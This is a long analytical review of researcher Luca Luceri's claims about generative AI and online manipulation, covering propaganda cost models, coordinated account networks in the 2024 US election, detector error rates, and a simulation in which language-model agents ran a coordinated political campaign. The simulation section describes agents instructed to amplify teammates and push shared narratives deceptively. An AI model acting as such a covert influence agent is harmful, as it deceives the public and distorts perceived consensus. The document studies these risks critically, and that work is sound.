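# Luca Luceri on generative AI, online manipulation and elections

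## Luceri's argument that AI makes online manipulation cheaper and more convincing

Luca Luceri is a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC) who studies covert influence campaigns on social media. He earned his doctorate at the University of Bern and is now a lead scientist at USC's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) and a research assistant professor of computer science. His ISI staff profile, *Luca Luceri, Ph.D*, lists him as co-principal investigator of INCAS, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funds to develop tools for detecting and tracking geopolitical influence campaigns. He studied bots and trolls before he began working on generative AI. He does most of his research with others, most often with Emilio Ferrara, who leads the laboratory where Luceri works and whose team uncovered extensive use of bots in the 2016 US presidential election.

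An *information operation* is an organised campaign, by a state or another group, to manipulate public opinion online. It often uses *inauthentic accounts*, which misrepresent who runs them or why. When such accounts act together while posing as independent users, researchers call this *coordinated inauthentic behaviour*. A *social bot* is an account run wholly or partly by software. In this research, a *troll* is an account that a person runs covertly for a campaign, rather than anyone who picks fights online. *Organic accounts* belong to ordinary users with no part in the campaign. Two newer terms come from generative AI. *AI-generated content* is text, images, audio or video produced by a generative model. A *generative agent* is a program in which a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) is given a persona and a memory and chooses its own actions.

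### What Luceri has said, and when

Luceri's public claims about generative AI grew bolder over nineteen months. In August 2024 he and Ferrara launched a project to monitor online talk about that year's presidential election. Lee (2024), in *The 2024 Election Integrity Initiative*, quoted Luceri describing a move from "bots that were simply retweeting content" to "the potential use of generative AI". Luceri went no further. The project's first memos on generative AI and the warnings about deepfake videos and invented celebrity endorsements came from Ferrara. Ferrara also wrote *Charting the Landscape of Nefarious Uses of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review of how people could use the technology to interfere in elections.

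By November 2024 Luceri was making this argument himself, after he and three co-authors found a network of 34 coordinated accounts on X. He told Lee, in *Researchers uncover an information operation threatening the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, that AI can "quickly scale up content production" and produce personalised propaganda that sways specific groups. He said the main risk was "an illusion of public consensus", which might influence susceptible people both online and offline and potentially affect their votes. In *Bolstering Democracy in the Age of AI*, an article he wrote alone for a magazine for computing students, Luceri (2025) asked whether elections can withstand threats including "AI-empowered computational propaganda".

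Luceri made the strongest version of this argument in March 2026, after a simulation in which AI agents coordinated without human direction. He told Ballon, in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, that disinformation campaigns "could soon be fully automated, faster, and much harder to detect". He said older bots only amplified content in ways that human operators had programmed, whereas generative agents can organise the campaign and write credible material that resonates with certain demographics.

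The three interviews appeared on USC's own news pages, which publicise the university's research, and each article carries a notice that it may contain AI-assisted content. The most dramatic lines in the 2026 article, about fringe views passing for mainstream and trust falling further, are Ballon's. Jinyi Ye, the doctoral student who led the study, said in the same article that coordinated agents can manufacture the appearance of consensus.

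Put together, Luceri's statements make an argument with four premises:

1. Generative AI cuts the cost of producing content and believable personas.
2. It lets a campaign tailor its messages to particular groups.
3. Many accounts saying the same thing create an illusion of consensus.
4. That illusion can change what people believe and how they vote.

Few people in the field would dispute the first two premises. *IO Factory* (2026), a paper on simulating influence campaigns, starts from the view that language models make fluent, tailored messages cheap to produce at scale. Luceri's own measurements bear mainly on the third premise, and only on half of it. He and his co-authors have found accounts acting in concert, on X and in simulation, but neither study asked human readers whether they came away believing that most people agreed. His team has also counted AI-generated content in election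 posts, which is evidence that AI is used but little evidence of what it costs. He asserts the fourth premise cautiously, using "might" and "could".

### What a propagandist saves

Influence campaigns used to need a lot of staff. Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA), the troll farm behind the best-known interference in the 2016 US election, had a team of 400 people producing content, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The most explicit attempt to estimate how much of that wage bill a language model could replace is a few years old. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compared the cost of writing short social media posts by hand with the cost of having a model draft them.

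A post written by a person costs the worker's hourly wage, *w*, divided by the number of posts the worker writes in an hour, *L*. Based on job advertisements and press reports on Russian operations, workers earned an estimated $1.41 to $9.53 and wrote an estimated 5 to 25 posts an hour. A post therefore cost between 6 cents and $1.91, and 44 cents on average.

Musser considered full automation unlikely for most campaigns at the time, so the main scenario has the model drafting and a person approving. That brings in two more quantities. The reviewer works *α* times as fast as a writer; Musser let this range from 2 to 10, borrowing from studies of programmers who used AI assistants. And only a share *p* of the drafts is usable. If computing costs *c* per draft, one usable post costs

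(*w* / (*αL*) + *c*) / *p*

and the team is cheaper than the human writer whenever this comes to less than *w* / *L*. Because *c* is small, the condition is close to *α* > 1/*p*: the speed-up has to exceed the number of drafts it takes to find a good one. Take the middle of each range, with a worker on $5.47 an hour who writes 15 posts or reviews 90 drafts. The handwritten post costs about 36 cents. If three drafts in four are usable and each costs a cent to generate, the machine-drafted post costs about 9.

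Musser then drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges. On average, using the model saved money once a quarter of its drafts were usable, though the plausible range for this threshold ran from 12% to 51%. With three quarters usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save around $3 million, or about two thirds of its writing costs, though the savings could be anywhere from $430,000 to $9.4 million. A campaign that large is realistic, since Twitter's disclosures implied that Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each exceeded ten million posts.

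AI companies could eliminate the saving by monitoring for misuse only if propagandists had no other model to use. If the only model on the market were monitored, a 4% chance of detection per output would send propagandists back to human writers. Once a slightly worse model is free to download, monitoring can add at most about $740,000 to the cost of the same ten-million-post campaign.

The estimates rest on a handful of reports about Russian wages and on prices from the GPT-4 era, but the breakdown of costs helps in interpreting Luceri's later claim. In Musser's human-machine team, the reviewer's wages are most of the remaining cost. Full automation removes the reviewer, leaving only the cost of computing, which Musser put at between 0.06 and 2.4 cents a post. Six months after Luceri's forecast, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026), in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence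 Campaigns*, reported in The New York Times that operators in Iran, China and Israel had run such campaigns, using AI agents for every stage from opening fake accounts to coordinating their messages. The campaigns, which US officials and security researchers described to the reporters, were crude.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied nearly 23,000 articles that the propaganda site DCWeekly.org published before and after it adopted AI. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University had exposed the site in 2023 as part of a Russian-backed network. Output doubled after the change, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, and the articles stayed as persuasive as before. So the first premise is well supported, at least for text.

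### Why cheap posts do not buy an audience

Musser's figures cover the cost of producing a post but not the cost of the accounts that publish it. Musser notes that a large network of accounts often costs more to maintain than its content costs to write. An account without followers reaches almost nobody unless the platform's ranking system promotes its posts, and a network big enough to matter gives the platform more to detect. Agents that open accounts by themselves remove some of this expense, but they don't supply followers.

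OpenAI has published several cases consistent with this argument. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a network that left at least several thousand comments on TikTok and Facebook, partly to flood the comment sections. None of the comments that the investigators found had more than single-digit likes, replies or shares, and most had none. In June 2026 OpenAI reported on China-linked accounts that had criticised the building of American data centres, and again found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity.

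OpenAI's report of 8 October 2026, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign, and this time some of the material spread. Antoniuk (2026) reported for the news site The Record, in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, that the Russians ran a sham research centre in Latin America and recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published was those employees' own research. ChatGPT supplied forged "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. The Iranians invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. They also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or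 replies.

NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that efforts to plant stories in established media seem to have reached more people than efforts built on fake social media accounts. In the Russian operation that went furthest, operatives posed, by their own account, as an education authority in Peru. They tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported on one event, a Polish outlet followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera. Very little of this needed a language model, and the Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. OpenAI concluded that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the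 pre-AI age".

AI mattered more to the Iranians. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson, told NPR that it gave them prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar operation would have struggled to produce a few years earlier. This supports Luceri's claim that AI makes manipulation more convincing. But the prose succeeded where editors published it to an existing readership, while the same operators' mass-produced comments drew little attention.

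This evidence is limited because OpenAI can observe only what people do with its own products, and the automated campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues described ran on Chinese models that anyone can download. Engagement is also a rough measure, since people may read a comment without liking it. CyberScoop, covering the June report, called engagement an imperfect but important indicator of impact.

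Falsehoods can also reach an audience through chatbots, not only through social media accounts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how, before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about a Senate candidate in Texas to people who had asked them questions. Luceri's argument is about accounts and does not cover this route.

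### Tailored messages

The second premise has been tested less. The Iranian articles show that a model can write for readers whose language the operators may not know well, which is a form of tailoring. The evidence that finer targeting works is weaker. *Don't Panic Yet*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's sceptical review of AI in the 2024 elections, lists the limited effectiveness of AI-driven microtargeting and the difficulty of reaching the intended audience among its reasons for thinking the alarm was overblown. Olejnik, summarising research on persuasion by chatbots, also reports that personalisation had limited effects, while the density of information in a message accounted for 44% of the persuasive impact.

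Luceri talks about targeting groups and demographics rather than individual voters, so these results do not contradict him outright. But they suggest that if AI propaganda persuades people, close tailoring to the reader is probably not the main reason.

### Whether influence campaigns persuade anyone

The warning depends most on the third and fourth premises, which have the least evidence behind them. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) wrote in October that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that questions remain about whether they influence public opinion at all.

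Part of the difficulty is that the best experiments measure persuasion among people who have agreed to take part. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) gave Americans news articles written by foreign propagandists or by GPT-3, a model from 2020, and asked how far they agreed with each article's thesis. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive, and they could match the originals when a fluent English speaker had edited the prompt or picked the best outputs. More recent work, discussed by Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026) in *Scaling Laws*, found that conversations with a chatbot can shift voters' preferences between candidates. In both settings, the researchers deliver the message to the participants, whereas a covert post has to catch the attention of someone scrolling past hundreds of others.

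Posting from many accounts might also add repetition. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* starts from the illusory truth effect, the well-established finding that people judge a statement truer after seeing it repeatedly. Older campaigns exploited this by posting the same text over and over, but the identical wording also exposed them. A language model can reword the message every time. This is a plausible mechanism for Luceri's third premise, though not quite the one he describes, because a claim can come to feel true through familiarity whether or not the reader thinks most people believe it.

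Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) write in *State-sponsored agenda setting* that earlier research on foreign campaigns found no change in votes or attitudes. They think this research may have looked for the wrong effects. In their study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, they examine whether a campaign can change what people talk about.

They examined Storm-1516, a campaign that researchers attribute to Russian-aligned actors. Between July 2023 and December 2024, it released 11 false stories claiming that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife had bought luxuries such as yachts, a vineyard, a Bugatti and Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had used those words in connection with Zelenskyy before, which made the stories' spread easier to measure. For each story, the researchers calculated how much its share of all X posts about the couple rose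 from the four weeks before release to the release week and the four weeks after. They did the same with Google searches. For a broader measure, they used a language model to sort a sample of 40,000 posts by whether the posts implied that Zelenskyy was corrupt.

| Share of posts or searches about Zelenskyy | Before release | Week of release | Following week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on X with the story's keywords | under 0.1% | 7.5% | 1% |
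| Posts on X implying corruption | 10% | about 17% | |
| Google searches for the story | about zero | over 5% | 2.5% |

X carried about 75,000 posts a day mentioning the couple, so 7.5% would be nearly 40,000 posts in an average week. The keyword count includes posts that mocked or debunked the story. The corruption measure leaves debunking out, but in a subset checked by human coders, its model caught only 58% of the posts they judged to imply corruption. The design also assumes that nothing else increased the same talk in the same week. That is easy to accept for "Bugatti" but less safe for corruption in general, where a real scandal could coincide with a fake one.

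When Dean Jackson interviewed Linvill and Warren for the website Tech Policy Press, Linvill said of the Russian operators, "They're not trying to change what anybody thinks, they're trying to change the conversation" (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*). If legislators respond to what their supporters seem to be discussing, a campaign can affect policy without changing anyone's mind. Luceri's argument therefore partly holds even if his fourth premise is false, because a distorted picture of public opinion can do harm by misleading politicians rather than voters. Warren and colleagues also give a reason not to dismiss that premise. Earlier studies compared people who had seen a campaign's own posts with people who had not, but many in the second group will have heard the story from someone else, so the measured effect is smaller than the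 true one.

The way the stories spread is a problem for Luceri's argument. Storm-1516 relied chiefly on paid influencers with large followings. Viginum, the French government unit that tracks foreign interference, examined 77 of the campaign's narratives and found no widespread use of bot networks or coordinated inauthentic accounts. The clearest measured success of recent propaganda therefore came from paying influencers to reach their existing audiences, and cheaper text does little to reduce that cost. The study also tracked the stories only through posts and searches, and did not examine whether any legislator had acted on them.

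## What his team found in the 2024 US election

Luceri and Ferrara's 2024 Election Integrity Initiative set out to collect political posts from many platforms during the presidential campaign. Earlier research had relied mainly on X, and the Initiative added TikTok, Telegram, Reddit and smaller sites such as Gab, Parler and Truth Social. About a dozen researchers and a similar number of student volunteers worked on it. They released their data for others to use, starting in July 2024 with 1.8 million TikTok videos. They also published technical memos without waiting for peer review, which can take a year or more. Luceri told Lee that one aim was to "make platforms accountable and regulators aware that something might be going on". The team's two main studies of generative AI in the election both use posts from X.

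### The network of 34 accounts

In *Uncovering coordinated cross-platform information operations*, Minici, Cinus, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) searched 17,826,799 tweets that about 2.7 million users had posted between May and July 2024. Their method connects accounts that share unusually similar links. It gives rare links more weight because two strangers may well post the same Fox News story but are unlikely to keep posting the same pages from obscure sites. In the May data, this produced a network of about 2,000 accounts, which the researchers narrowed to the 34 most strongly tied to the rest. In earlier tests on known influence campaigns, more than 99% of the accounts the method picked out at a strict threshold belonged to the campaign.

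The method ignores a site's politics and credibility, so the researchers learned what the accounts were promoting only by examining them by hand. Fifteen had the same sentence in their bios, with the same spelling mistake: "Are you tired of fake news? clik on the link below". Several listed identical hashtags in the same order. The accounts backed Trump and promoted a YouTube channel and six mock news sites, four of which carried the same articles under different names.

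AI had a small part in this. Two researchers inspected the images by eye and agreed that four of the accounts had posted AI-generated ones. The published examples show Biden as weak, symbolised by a pill, and Trump with a lion and signs of military strength. The rest of the evidence points to ordinary copying. Three accounts separately posted the same picture, supposedly of black voters supporting Trump, that someone had put on Reddit four years earlier. The paper reports no test of whether a language model wrote the mock sites' articles, so AI may have done more than the images suggest. Luceri told Lee that AI can produce personalised propaganda, but this network showed no sign of it. A model could have written fifteen different bios in seconds, although the shared links would still have exposed the accounts.

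By 25 October 2024 X had suspended eight of the 34 accounts and restricted two. Minici and colleagues argue that the campaign had gained considerable traction by then. More than 500 accounts had shared the mock sites by 1 July, and tweets linking to them averaged 5,600 a day before settling at around 1,000. But that works out to about ten tweets a day per account at the peak, which makes the accounts look more like further automated accounts, missed by the strict threshold, than like an audience. The paper does not identify who ran the network, and someone seeking traffic for a YouTube channel might have behaved in much the same way as someone trying to sway voters.

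Other researchers found networks that relied far more on AI. Clemson University's *Digital Yard Signs* describes at least 686 AI-run accounts that had published over 130,000 posts since January 2024 to try to influence the election. DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) reports that Elise Thomas, an independent researcher, found several dozen more accounts. She confirmed her suspicions by searching for posts that contained a model's refusal or otherwise revealed that AI had written them.

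### Counting AI-generated posts

Luceri's team also tried to measure AI-generated content across the whole election conversation. *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examined 24.7 million tweets and 2.5 million images that 3.1 million users posted from July to September 2024.

For text, they trained a classifier to distinguish human tweets about the 2020 election, which predate ChatGPT, from imitations by GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama. They took the prompt for the imitations from *Exposing cross-platform coordinated inauthentic activity in the run-up to the 2024 US Election*. For that follow-up to the network study, Cinus, Minici, Luceri and Ferrara (2025) looked for AI-written text among coordinated and organic accounts on several platforms. For images, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each picture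 was AI-generated and recorded its one-word answer.

| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged as AI-generated | 1.37% | 12.33% |
| Accounts that posted at least one flagged item | 5.5% | 23.2% |
| Accounts behind 80% of flagged items | about 3% | about 10% |
| Superspreaders | 175 | 128 |
| Right-leaning / left-leaning superspreaders | 77 / 74 | 64 / 24 |

Chen and colleagues call the sharing of AI content highly concentrated because 3% of "text sharers" and 10% of "image sharers" account for 80% of it. These percentages only make sense as shares of everyone who posted text or images. The classifier flagged about 339,000 tweets from 171,000 accounts. Each of those accounts posted at least one, so the least active 97% of them must have posted nearly half the total, not 20%. The 3% who posted most of the flagged text are therefore more than half of the 5.5% who posted any, and the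 10% who posted most of the flagged images are over 40% of those who posted any. So a fairly broad group of users posted AI content. Fake news was much more concentrated. In 2016, 0.1% of Twitter users shared nearly 80% of it, according to research the paper cites.

The researchers defined superspreaders as the top 1% of accounts on a measure adapted from the h-index, which is used to gauge scientists' influence. An account scores 5 if it has posted five AI-generated items that were each retweeted at least five times. Among the superspreaders of images, 82.8% paid for X Premium, compared with 34.5% of the ordinary sharers of AI text. Premium gives subscribers priority in replies and searches, so it may have helped these accounts find an audience, or accounts with an audience may be more willing to pay for it.

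Superspreaders also behaved more like bots, according to Botometer, a tool that uses an account's past activity to estimate how likely it is to be automated. Their scores clustered around 0.2 and 0.6, and the second cluster suggests that a good number were automated. But Botometer could score only accounts created before May 2023, so it missed any that a campaign had opened for the election.

### How far detector errors could change the count

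Every detector flags some human work by mistake, and when AI content is rare these mistakes can outnumber the correct flags. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the text classifier catches 96% of AI-written tweets and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If the true share of AI-written tweets is *π*, then

0.96*π* + 0.01(1 − *π*) = 0.0137

which gives

*π* = (0.0137 − 0.01) / (0.96 − 0.01) ≈ 0.004

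The true share would be about 0.4%, less than a third of the reported figure, and people would have written nearly three in four of the flagged tweets. The profile of the text superspreaders would also be doubtful, since many of them might be people who write formulaically.

Chen and colleagues report an F1 score rather than the two error rates. F1 combines the share of AI items that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Both detectors scored 0.96 out of 1. On test sets like theirs, half human and half AI, a detector with that score could have a false-positive rate anywhere from zero to about 8%. The election data narrow that range for text, because a classifier that flags 1.37% of all tweets can hardly be flagging more than 1.37% of the human ones. If it otherwise worked as well on election tweets as on the test set, the true share of AI text was between almost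 nothing and 1.5%.

The image figure is more reliable. Even with a false-positive rate of 8%, more than 4% of the images would be AI-generated. This assumes that GPT-4o classified election images as accurately as the test images. The human-made images in the test set were a random sample from the web and probably included few political memes.

*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) is a useful comparison because it does report both error rates for its detector, measured on images from the same social media data. The detector recognised 99.2% of real images and 77.9% of AI-generated ones. It flagged 5.86% of images across X, Bluesky and Reddit, and 7.9% on X alone. The same correction raises these figures to about 6.6% and 9.2%. The figure for X is not far below the 12% that Luceri's team reported for the United States, so an estimate of roughly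 one image in ten seems plausible.

### Memes, fan art and fakes

An AI-generated post does not necessarily deceive anyone. Few people will mistake a picture of Trump with a lion for a news photograph, and someone who uses ChatGPT to edit a post about inflation may sincerely hold the views in it. However, the old Reddit picture in the 34-account network misled people about its origin without AI. Chen and colleagues' detectors cannot distinguish deceptive posts from non-deceptive ones.

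Livernoche and colleagues used a second model to sort the flagged Canadian images by purpose. About 49% were benign or non-political, and many of the non-political ones were only logo edits or overlays. Politically harmful images received 0.12% of views on X. Realistic fabrications that could pass for news were less common but drew more views than most other political images. The researchers conclude that a few believable fakes are more dangerous than a large number of AI images.

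In May 2025 Luceri's team revised its American study to cover images only. The new version, *Synthetic Politics* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), compares replies to superspreaders' AI and non-AI images. The AI images drew more positive and less toxic replies. Supporters may have been enjoying partisan art, but people who mistake a flattering fake for a real photograph may also respond warmly. *The Meme Is the Message*, an analysis of 239,526 Instagram images from the 2024 campaign, found that being a meme predicted engagement better than being AI-generated, although memes made with AI did especially well.

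### The case that AI mattered little

In their sceptical review for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that the predicted effects of AI on the 2024 elections did not happen, and that politicians' willingness to lie and break norms mattered much more. They point out that a flood of AI misinformation can do harm only if AI helps producers of misinformation more than producers of reliable information, the material reaches people, and it affects them.

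Simon and Altay consider the second condition the main obstacle. Voters already see more political messages than they can take in. The internet also had plenty of misinformation before generative AI, since anyone can put a false caption on an old photograph. People who want such material look for it and find it easily, so producing more does not create more demand. As for the third condition, even expensive campaigns struggle to persuade. In one experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. Shortly before the vote, Darren Linvill of Clemson, who helped to expose the network of 686 accounts, similarly told Axios that AI-powered posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters (*AI is already making it easier to spread election lies*, 2024).

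The 34-account network partly supports this argument, because its operators relied mostly on copied text and an old picture. The count of AI-generated content is harder to use as evidence for or against it, because it measures what people posted, whereas Simon and Altay's objection concerns what people saw and whether it changed them. Retweets and replies are some indication of attention, and the superspreaders show that some AI images found an audience. But the study has no figures for views, beliefs or votes, and its data stop on 30 September, five weeks before election day. In the Canadian data, where the researchers had view counts, AI-generated images made up 7.9% of the images posted on X but only 0.52% of the views. If the same was true in the United States, people saw far less AI content than the 12% figure suggests.

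AI could also damage elections without changing any votes, by making people doubt the result. For *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Christoffersen (2026) surveyed about 1,000 American adults during the 2024 election and a similar number afterwards. In both surveys, the more often people reported seeing suspected AI campaign material, the less confidence they had in the election. This does not establish that the material lowered their confidence, because people who already distrust elections may be quicker to suspect a fake. Simon and Altay suggest that alarm about AI may itself reduce trust. If they are right, public warnings from researchers, including Luceri, could add to the distrust.

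### Evidence from 2026

In a newer study, *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, published in PLOS ONE in November, Grimme (2026) looks for campaigns rather than single posts, arguing that judging each message separately ignores the connections between them. Grimme scores individual messages with a detector, then looks for AI-written posts that cluster by time, user and topic. When Grimme planted artificial campaigns in real streams of posts, the method recovered them clearly. In data from the 2024 presidential election, Grimme found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, saw little change in the daily share of AI text between July and September. Detector errors are less of a threat to Grimme's finding, since a constant rate of false positives would inflate the total without making it rise, though a change in what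 people were discussing or how they wrote could still make it rise.

Graphika, a company that sells monitoring of online influence campaigns, described operations against three elections in early 2026 and called AI an essential part of each. The evidence is good for two of them. Before Bangladesh's general election in February, Facebook users circulated AI-generated videos of supposed authority figures. One showed a retired Pakistani officer urging people not to vote for the Jamaat-e-Islami party. When Tibetan exiles voted the same month, accounts that Graphika ties to Spamouflage, a Chinese state-linked operation, published AI-generated articles in English and Tibetan. On X, 103 coordinated accounts posted AI cartoons attacking candidates.

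The third case is weaker. Before Colombia's parliamentary elections in March, 176 inauthentic accounts on X posted thousands of links, about one post a minute around the clock. Some of the material attacked President Gustavo Petro and some supported him. Fragments of code in the posts suggest that the operators had automated the accounts, but people did this long before language models existed, and Graphika only infers that AI might have helped to write the software.

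Graphika gives no audience figures for any of the three, so its report can't be used to answer the objection about attention. Simon and Altay allow that AI-generated content could have more effect where little other information is available, and the Tibetan case fits that exception. Few outlets cover an exile election in Tibetan, and outsiders who wanted to interfere used to have trouble producing fluent translations. The exception may also apply to the chatbots that repeated a fake video's claims about a Senate candidate in Texas. A count of posts on X, like the one Luceri's team made in 2024, would not have included the chatbots' answers.

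## AI agents that coordinate without human direction

Luceri's team studied the 2024 election by counting accounts and posts. Such counts can suggest that someone used AI, but they can't show how much of the planning a machine did. In March 2026 Luceri told Ballon that it was "already technically possible" for even simple AI agents to coordinate, amplify each other and push shared narratives without human control. His evidence is a simulation. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2026), Orlando, Ye and five colleagues, including Luceri and Ferrara, built a small imitation of X, filled it with generative agents and told some of them to run a political campaign.

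### Scripted bots and generative agents

A scripted bot is fairly easy to detect because it repeats itself, for example by always retweeting a particular account or answering a hashtag with a stock message. Even if a message gets little response, the bot keeps posting it until someone changes the script.

A generative agent starts from a goal. In the simulation, each agent could post, comment, re-share and follow others. The language model wrote each agent's next contribution using information about how its earlier posts had done and what others were posting. However, the agents were not entirely free, because a random number generator selected their actions and the model supplied the content, according to an earlier version of the study by Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025).

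### What the simulated campaign did

Most of the tests used 50 agents. Ten were operators, whose job was to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they had at the start. The other forty simulated ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of the simulated users shared the campaign's politics and half opposed it. All fifty agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and in every round an agent received up to 100 recommended posts, half from accounts it followed and half picked at random from the rest.

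The researchers compared three conditions, with ten runs of each. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they talked privately every five rounds to review how their posts had performed, and each proposed three ideas. A separate coordinating agent counted the proposals and sent back the five most popular as the group's strategy.

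| | Shared goal only | Known teammates | Group strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to teammates | 83% | 96% | 95% | |
| Network density | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Text similarity | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Co-retweet similarity | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Re-shares per operator post by ordinary agents | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | |
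| Comments per operator post by ordinary agents | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | |
| Audience diversity | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | |

Network density is the share of possible links within a group that its members used at least once, by commenting or re-sharing. Text similarity compares the meanings of posts, which software represents as lists of numbers, and two posts with much the same meaning score close to 1. Co-retweet similarity measures how far two agents re-shared the same posts. Audience diversity measures how evenly the interactions an operator received were spread across ordinary agents. It is 1 − *G*, where *G* is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, and would be 1 if every ordinary agent had interacted with the operator equally often.

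The figures in the last three rows are identical to those in the 2025 version, which had only three runs per condition, so they are probably still based on three runs.

### How far a shared goal went

Operators who had no information about their teammates still directed 83% of their re-shares to one another, compared with about 18% if they had chosen at random among the other 49 agents. Co-retweet similarity was 0.11 among ordinary agents and 0.35 among operators with a group strategy, and the shared goal alone accounts for two thirds of that difference.

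The hashtag probably explains much of this. Only the operators had it at first, so its use marked a post as theirs. An agent instructed to spread it would find it mainly in its teammates' posts, whether or not it could identify them as teammates. The operators also had nearly identical instructions, so they would tend to write similar posts and share similar ones. The ordinary agents ran on the same model but were much less alike, which suggests that the common instructions mattered more than the common model.

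So "coordination" in this condition means that separate agents behaved alike, not that they organised anything. A platform's users might not notice the difference, but Luceri claims that agents can now organise campaigns, and the other two conditions are better evidence for that.

### Why knowing one's teammates nearly matched planning

Orlando and colleagues found that operators who knew which agents were their teammates coordinated almost as closely as those who planned together. They attribute this to imitation. When explaining their actions, the agents often cited what teammates had already done. One re-shared a post because several teammates had engaged with it, and another repeated a message that had been well received earlier. If every agent copies whatever is visibly working for the team, the group converges without planning together. The planners' strategies included boosting popular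 posts and keeping to shared phrases, which is roughly what imitation produces.

The small size of the group also left very little room for planning to add links. Ten operators have 90 possible links, counting each direction separately, and operators who knew their teammates were already using 81 of them, a density of 0.90. The researchers acknowledge this saturation as a limitation.

Planning made more difference on measures that had more room to rise. Learning the teammates' names accounted for only three eighths of the total gain in co-retweet similarity between the first condition and the third, and about a fifth of the gain in text similarity. The paper reports these gains as statistically significant, but its tests treat every pair of agents or posts as a separate observation, even though each agent appears in many pairs and there were only ten runs.

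The conference paper adds the larger simulation that USC mentioned in its publicity, with 100 operators and 400 ordinary agents over 300 rounds. Each agent had a 4% chance of acting in any round, or about 12 turns in total. Density was far lower than in the smaller simulation, since no operator could reach 99 teammates in 12 turns. It rose from 0.028 with a shared goal to 0.044 with known teammates and 0.048 with a group strategy. Co-retweet similarity rose across the same three conditions, from 0.28 to 0.32 to 0.40. The general pattern holds at ten times the size, and planning again has its largest effect on what the agents choose to re-share. But the paper does not report variation between runs for this version, or coordination figures for its ordinary agents.

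A bigger problem with the comparison is that the instructions for the second condition also ordered the operators to coordinate with their named teammates. The paper describes this condition as "simply revealing" which agents share a goal, and states that no condition included explicit coordination guidelines. An operator that re-shared a teammate's post might have worked out that this would help, or it might just have followed the order. Giving the agents the names without the order would have separated the two explanations. Until someone tries that, the finding is that agents coordinate well when they know their allies and have orders to work with them. This is still useful, because a real campaign would have no reason to leave the order out.

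### What "without human control" covers

In the simulation, people chose the candidate, the hashtag and the team members, and wrote the instructions. The agents then ran for 50 rounds without anyone approving a post. Ballon describes the same division of labour, in which someone sets a goal and designates the agents as a team before they take over. This supports Luceri's claim if "control" means supervising the work as it happens. It doesn't show agents starting a campaign or choosing its aims, and Luceri has not claimed that they do.

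His phrase "even simple AI agents" also needs a qualification. When the researchers tried smaller models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters compared with Llama 3.3's 70 billion, the agents often struggled to write campaign posts that fitted their context. This limitation offers little protection, though, because Llama 3.3 is free and well behind the best models of 2026.

### An audience made of language models

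The simulation provides much less evidence about persuasion, because the campaign and its audience both ran on the same model, Llama, and no people read the posts. The rise in re-shares per post from 0.75 to 1.19 means that Llama agents re-shared Llama-written posts more often.

Even this audience's response was limited. With better coordination, the operators' posts drew more re-shares but not more comments, and the re-shares did not come from a wider spread of agents. The average chain of re-shares and comments starting from an operator's post grew from 3.7 to 4.4 posts. The hashtag appeared in 42% of original posts when the operators shared a goal and 54% when they had a group strategy, but these percentages include the operators' own posts, and the 42% figure varied widely between runs.

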